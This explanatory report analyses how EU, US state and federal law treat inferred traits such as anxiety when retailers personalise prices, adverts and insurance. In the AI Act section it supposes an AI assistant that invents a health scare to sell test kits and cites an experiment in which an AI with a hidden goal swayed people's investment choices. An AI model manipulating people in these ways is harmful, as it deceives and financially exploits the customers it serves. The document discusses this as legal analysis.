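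California's Consumer Privacy Act also requires companies to use data only in ways that are reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose for which they collected it. In 2025 the health website Healthline agreed to pay $1.55 million after the state's attorney general accused it of breaking this and other rules. It had shared with advertisers the titles of articles people read, some of which suggested that the reader had just received a diagnosis. The attorney general's office is now examining how the act applies to personalised prices, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (2026).

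### When an inference counts as health data

Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to "special categories" of data. Bird & Bird's *What is in a name?* quotes the list, which covers data revealing ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or trade union membership, as well as genetic data, biometric data used for identification, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. A company may not use this data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent.

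In case C-184/20, decided on 1 August 2022, the Court of Justice ruled on how this list applies to inferences. Lithuania's ethics commission had published declarations of interests online, including the names of people's partners. A partner's name isn't on the list, but readers can often use it to infer someone's sexual orientation. The court held that Article 9 also covers data that reveal a listed trait indirectly, "following an intellectual operation involving deduction or cross-referencing", as quoted in Wyrick Robbins' *Special Category Edition*.

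Two later rulings on this principle are more relevant to shopping. In 2023, in a case about Meta, the court held that Article 9 can apply regardless of whether the revealed information is correct or the company wanted it. In 2024, it held that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data, even without a prescription and though the buyer may be ordering for somebody else.

Applied to the anxious customer, these rulings give very different protection to records that look similar:

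| What the retailer records | Does Article 9 apply? |
|---|---|
| Ordered a pharmacy-only medicine | Yes |
| "Probably has high blood pressure" | Yes, even if the guess is wrong |
| "Probably has an anxiety disorder" | Yes, because health includes mental health |
| "Worries about health" | Unclear, because worrying isn't an illness |
| "Will pay extra to avoid risk" | Not unless it reveals a listed trait |

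Risk tolerance therefore doesn't get the same protection as health or politics. It is still personal data, so the customer can ask for a copy of the label and object to its use. But the retailer might not need consent, because the GDPR lets companies use ordinary personal data for "legitimate interests" unless the person's own interests outweigh them. The list of specially protected data mostly covers the kinds of label that trait prediction produces. A company that worked out exactly how much money someone would give up for safety would face weaker rules, even though that figure would be more useful for setting the price it charges them.

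Whether Article 9 applies can depend on how the company reached its estimate. If the retailer's software inferred caution from the medicine order, it used health data, and Article 9 applies to that use. If it inferred the same caution from a phone-insurance deductible, Article 9 probably doesn't apply.

The ruling's breadth causes the opposite problem. Baker McKenzie's *Sensitive Data under the CJEU's Spotlight* reads it to mean that the mere possibility of inferring a protected trait triggers the prohibition. In the study of Amazon orders, buying pickles was weak evidence that a customer was White, so on a literal reading, a grocer would need an exception to store almost any shopping list. The court set no minimum probability, so regulators must decide how strong the evidence has to be. Addleshaw Goddard's *CJEU issue decision on special category data* considers the ruling mostly a restatement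 of existing law, but expects it to embolden regulators.

In 2022 Britain's Information Commissioner's Office fined Easylife, a catalogue retailer much like the one in the example, £1.35 million under the UK GDPR. When a customer bought a "trigger product" such as a jar opener or a dinner tray, Easylife assumed they might have arthritis and phoned to sell them joint patches. It had profiled about 145,000 people without telling them or getting their consent. After Easylife appealed, the regulator agreed to reduce the fine to £250,000, less than £2 for each person profiled.

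Norway, which also applies the GDPR, fined the dating app Grindr 65 million kroner (about €6.5 million) in 2021 for sharing users' data with advertisers without valid consent. The regulator treated the mere fact that someone used Grindr as information about their sexual orientation. In October 2026 the German news site netzpolitik.org, on its page *Digitaler Omnibus*, reported a record fine for a Microsoft subsidiary over sensitive Grindr data. All these cases concerned listed traits, not estimates of someone's caution.

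### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes as an attempt to cut businesses' compliance costs. A leaked draft would have limited several special categories to data that reveal a trait directly, which would have largely undone the ruling in C-184/20. The Commission dropped that limit before publishing the proposal.

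The member states' governments agreed on their position on 21 October 2026. They want to keep the current definition of personal data, as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, whose members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website that scores them on privacy. For now, the court's interpretation of the rules on inferred traits still applies.

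### Inferences under American state law

California's act explicitly counts inferences as personal information when a company draws them to build a profile of someone's preferences, psychological trends, attitudes or behaviour. "Anxious about health" and "will pay extra to avoid risk" both fit this definition, so California avoids Europe's difficulty over which label counts as health data.

But the act mainly gives people a right to see such labels. In 2022 the state's attorney general advised that companies must disclose the inferences they generate themselves if a customer asks, although they needn't reveal the algorithm. The customer can also stop the retailer from selling the label to others. The right to delete covers only information that a company collected from the customer, so it doesn't cover a label the retailer produced itself.

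Washington State's My Health My Data Act goes further for health data. It requires consent to collect or share health data beyond what a requested product or service needs, and it defines health data to include what a company infers from other information, including by machine learning. A retailer would need a customer's permission to use thermometer purchases to guess at an illness, but probably not to estimate only the customer's attitude to risk.

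### A right to reasonable inferences

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, who study law and ethics at Oxford, argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that European law protects the data used in an analysis much better than the conclusions drawn from it. People can correct a wrong address but have little power to challenge a wrong opinion of their character. In 2014, for example, the EU's Court of Justice decided that applicants for residence permits had no right to see the legal analysis in their files, because the analysis wasn't personal data.

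Their proposed right would apply to "high-risk" inferences. These are ones that invade privacy or damage a reputation, or that are hard to verify and influence important decisions. Before using such an inference, a company would have to explain:

1. why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference;
2. why the inference is relevant to the decision or purpose; and
3. whether the data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable.

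People could then challenge inferences that they considered unreasonable.

In the anxious customer's case, this would also require the retailer to explain why a deductible is a fair guide to someone's state of mind. That would be difficult, since a customer may choose a low deductible because of a known illness, an exaggerated idea of the risk or a salesperson's advice. The retailer would also have to explain why anxiety is relevant to the price of a monitor, and could honestly say only that anxious people will pay more.

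Wachter and Mittelstadt acknowledge that the right would have to be balanced against trade secrets, freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business. Inferences about values are also hard to test for accuracy. A company can check a guess about diabetes by asking people whether they have it, but it can't check a guess about a value tradeoff in the same way, because several combinations of beliefs and preferences can produce the same choices. A strict accuracy test might therefore rule out nearly every inference about values, including ones that help an adviser recommend suitable cover. Testing for accuracy also requires collecting more data, which is often sensitive.

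A model could also pass a test of statistical reliability if it works well on average but badly for a minority. This happened when Llama was used to guess people's gender from their ChatGPT histories. The company would have to report results for each group, which again requires knowing who belongs to each one.

Accurate inferences can still be used to exploit people. A retailer that labels a customer correctly can overcharge them more reliably. Only the requirement that an inference be relevant and acceptable for its purpose addresses this, and people disagree about what is acceptable, so it may be simpler to regulate particular uses.

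European courts have since moved part of the way towards the proposal. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. In 2025, in a case about a phone company that refused a woman a €10-a-month contract, it held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how an automated decision system used their data. Both rulings apply only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. European regulators' guidance suggests that a personalised price could qualify if it were high enough to shut someone out of a product, so an extra $15 for a monitor is unlikely to qualify.

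### Adverts and persuasion

The EU's Digital Services Act bans online platforms from showing adverts based on profiling that uses the GDPR's special categories of data. Unlike the GDPR, it makes no exception for consent. If a social network infers from its data that the customer has high blood pressure, it therefore may not use that inference to show them an advert for test kits.

However, the ban has large gaps. It covers platforms that publish other people's content or offers, such as social networks and marketplaces, and exempts most small ones. If the retailer sells only its own goods, the ban doesn't stop it from placing the same advert on its own website. The ban also doesn't cover an advert aimed at people who "will pay extra to avoid risk", unless that label rests on health data or another special category. In both cases the customer can still object to direct marketing under the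 GDPR, and the retailer must then stop profiling them for it, but few people will object if they have never seen the label.

There is some evidence that the ban changes what companies do. In 2024, after civil-society groups complained and the Commission asked questions, LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers target European users by the LinkedIn groups they had joined, because membership could reveal a listed trait. The Commission didn't have to prove that any advertiser had used the feature to target people by such a trait.

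The frightening AI assistant comes closer to breaching the EU's AI Act, which has banned certain manipulative practices since February 2025. The main ban applies only if the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These must materially distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leading them to make a decision they otherwise wouldn't have made. That decision must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

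An accurate advert for test kits doesn't meet the first condition, and neither does a price of $75. An assistant that invents a health scare to sell a $40 kit meets it, but probably doesn't cause significant harm. The Act's introductory text describes such harm as a sufficiently important effect on health or financial interests. The ban would probably apply if the same assistant persuaded the customer to stop taking a prescribed drug or to spend their savings on useless tests.

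Another ban covers AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, again only if significant harm is likely. A severe anxiety disorder might count as a disability, but an ordinary dislike of risk would not.

Focusing on technique leaves out some effective influence. In the experiment by Akbulut and colleagues, an AI that had a hidden goal but was told not to deceive changed nearly as many people's investment choices as one told to manipulate. The EU's older consumer law has a lower threshold. It forbids misleading or aggressive selling that distorts what people buy, even if the harm isn't significant. It would cover the invented health scare over a $40 kit, whether it came from an AI or a person.

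### Prices

Since 2022, online sellers in the EU have had to tell customers when they use automated decision-making to personalise a price. A seller that based a price on a customer's anxiety wouldn't have to disclose that, or what other customers paid.

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, in force since 10 November 2025, requires the notice "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." The National Law Review notes an exception for insurers. The anxious customer would therefore see the notice beside the $75 monitor, but not necessarily beside their insurance quote.

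Novak (2026) reports in *What's the Difference Between Surveillance Pricing and Dynamic Pricing?* that subscribers to the *Washington Post* learned from the notice that the newspaper used an algorithm to set their prices. In June 2026, a lawsuit accused the paper of unfair and deceptive practices. Without the notice, subscribers might never have known there was anything to challenge.

New York's legislature went further in June 2026 by passing the One Fair Price Act, which would forbid businesses to set individual prices using personal data such as purchase history, income or inferred household size. The governor has until 31 December 2026 to act on it, according to Wilson Sonsini's *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing* (2026). Penalties would reach $5,000 for a first violation and $20,000 for each later violation, according to Loeb & Loeb's *One Fair Price Act* (2026).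 EPIC's *New York Becomes Third State to Pass Surveillance Pricing Ban* (2026) reports that Maryland and Connecticut passed bans earlier. The New York City Council approved its own ban in November, according to Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing*.

A ban of this kind protects the anxious customer better than Europe's list of sensitive traits, because it applies whenever the retailer used the customer's purchase history to set the price, regardless of whether anxiety counts as health data or the label is accurate. But Olshan's *Not Coming to a Retailer Near You* notes that the New York bill explicitly allows discounts, coupons and loyalty programmes. A retailer could list the monitor at $75 for everyone and send $15 coupons to the customers it considers relaxed. The ban's effect will depend on whether the law treats such a coupon as an ordinary promotion or as a personalised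 price.

### Federal action in the United States

No federal law bans personalised pricing in general. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act only against unfair or deceptive practices. Its draft *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing*, published on 19 August 2026, explains how it would apply that power. The draft was a surprise because the Trump administration had ended an earlier FTC study of the subject in 2025, as Novak (2026) notes in *Trump's FTC Wants You to Call Surveillance Pricing 'Personalized Pricing'*.

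Under the draft, a company probably breaks the law if it personalises a price that customers reasonably expect to be the same for everybody and doesn't clearly tell them. Calling the price "specially selected" wouldn't be enough. The company should disclose that the price is personal, on what basis, and what types of data it used.

One of the draft's examples is a shop that charges a customer more for a home-security system because court records show that they were recently the victim of a crime. Like the blood-pressure monitor, the system is a hedge, and the shop charges more because it expects the customer to be afraid. The retailer in the anxious customer's case would therefore have to disclose that it had estimated their willingness to pay from their purchases. If it did, the draft might not prohibit the pricing, because the FTC takes no position on whether some fully disclosed personalised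 prices are unfair.

The draft isn't binding, and the FTC would still have to prove a violation in each case. Critics such as the think tank Center for American Progress want more than the draft offers. Its *5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans From AI-Fueled Surveillance Pricing* (2026) argues for both disclosure and limits on how businesses use personal data.

On 28 October 2026 the FTC also ordered nine companies to explain how they set prices and, in some cases, workers' pay. They are Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Target and Walmart. Each has 45 days from receiving its order, so the answers are due in about mid-December. James (2026) points out in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* that the orders belong to a market study and don't accuse any of the companies of breaking the law. The answers may provide evidence of how often large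 companies use these tools, which the FTC's 2025 findings lacked.

Congress is at an earlier stage. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on 4 August, and the House Oversight Committee (2026), which has its own inquiry, asked the FTC in September for a briefing on the draft. Private lawsuits are moving faster. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* describes a growing wave of class actions.

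### Insurance prices

The FTC's draft treats insurance differently because its price has to reflect each customer's risk. That reason doesn't justify charging someone more for being anxious if they are no riskier to insure.

Some insurance rules already limit which inferences about customers can affect prices. In 2015 California's insurance commissioner told car and home insurers to stop basing premiums on people's willingness to pay more than others with the same risk. Federal law is stricter about health policies that Americans buy for themselves. Premiums for these policies may vary only with age, location, tobacco use and the number of people covered, so an insurer could not charge customers more for being anxious, however confidently it had inferred their anxiety.

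Since January 2022, Britain has barred insurers from charging loyal customers more to renew a home or motor policy than they would charge an equivalent new customer who bought through the same channel. The Financial Conduct Authority has enforced the rule. In 2023, Direct Line agreed to repay customers it had overcharged at renewal, which it estimated would cost about £30 million.

A regulator can easily check the rule by comparing two prices, without examining anyone's motives. Because it relies on that comparison, the rule would not help the anxious customer much. It doesn't cover health insurance, and it compares new customers with old ones, so an insurer that charged every anxious customer more from the first day could comply. It would still have to meet the Authority's general requirement that products offer fair value.

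### Who benefits from personalised offers

Limits on personalised prices would also cost some buyers money. *Customer data is moving deeper into pricing decisions* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports testimony for the Senate hearing by the marketing professor Z. John Zhang, who argued that personalised pricing lets companies charge price-sensitive customers less and sell to people who would otherwise go without. The experiment with the recruitment company supports his argument, since most customers would have paid less under personalised pricing, although customers as a group would have been worse off.

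The people offered lower prices aren't necessarily those who most need them. A healthy person buying a monitor out of curiosity won't pay a high price, so the software offers them a low one. Someone who has just had a frightening diagnosis will pay what the shop asks. The FTC's draft cites research suggesting that consumers become less likely to benefit as personalised pricing becomes more sophisticated. Competition helps, but consumers can be worse off when only some companies in a market can personalise prices than when all or none can.

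Personalisation that doesn't change the price is easier to defend. Knowing that a customer dislikes risk, an adviser could recommend a lower deductible, or point out that the customer already owns a monitor and doesn't need a second. The GDPR permits this even with health data if the customer explicitly agrees. New York's bill wouldn't prevent it, because the bill restricts only the use of personal data to set prices.
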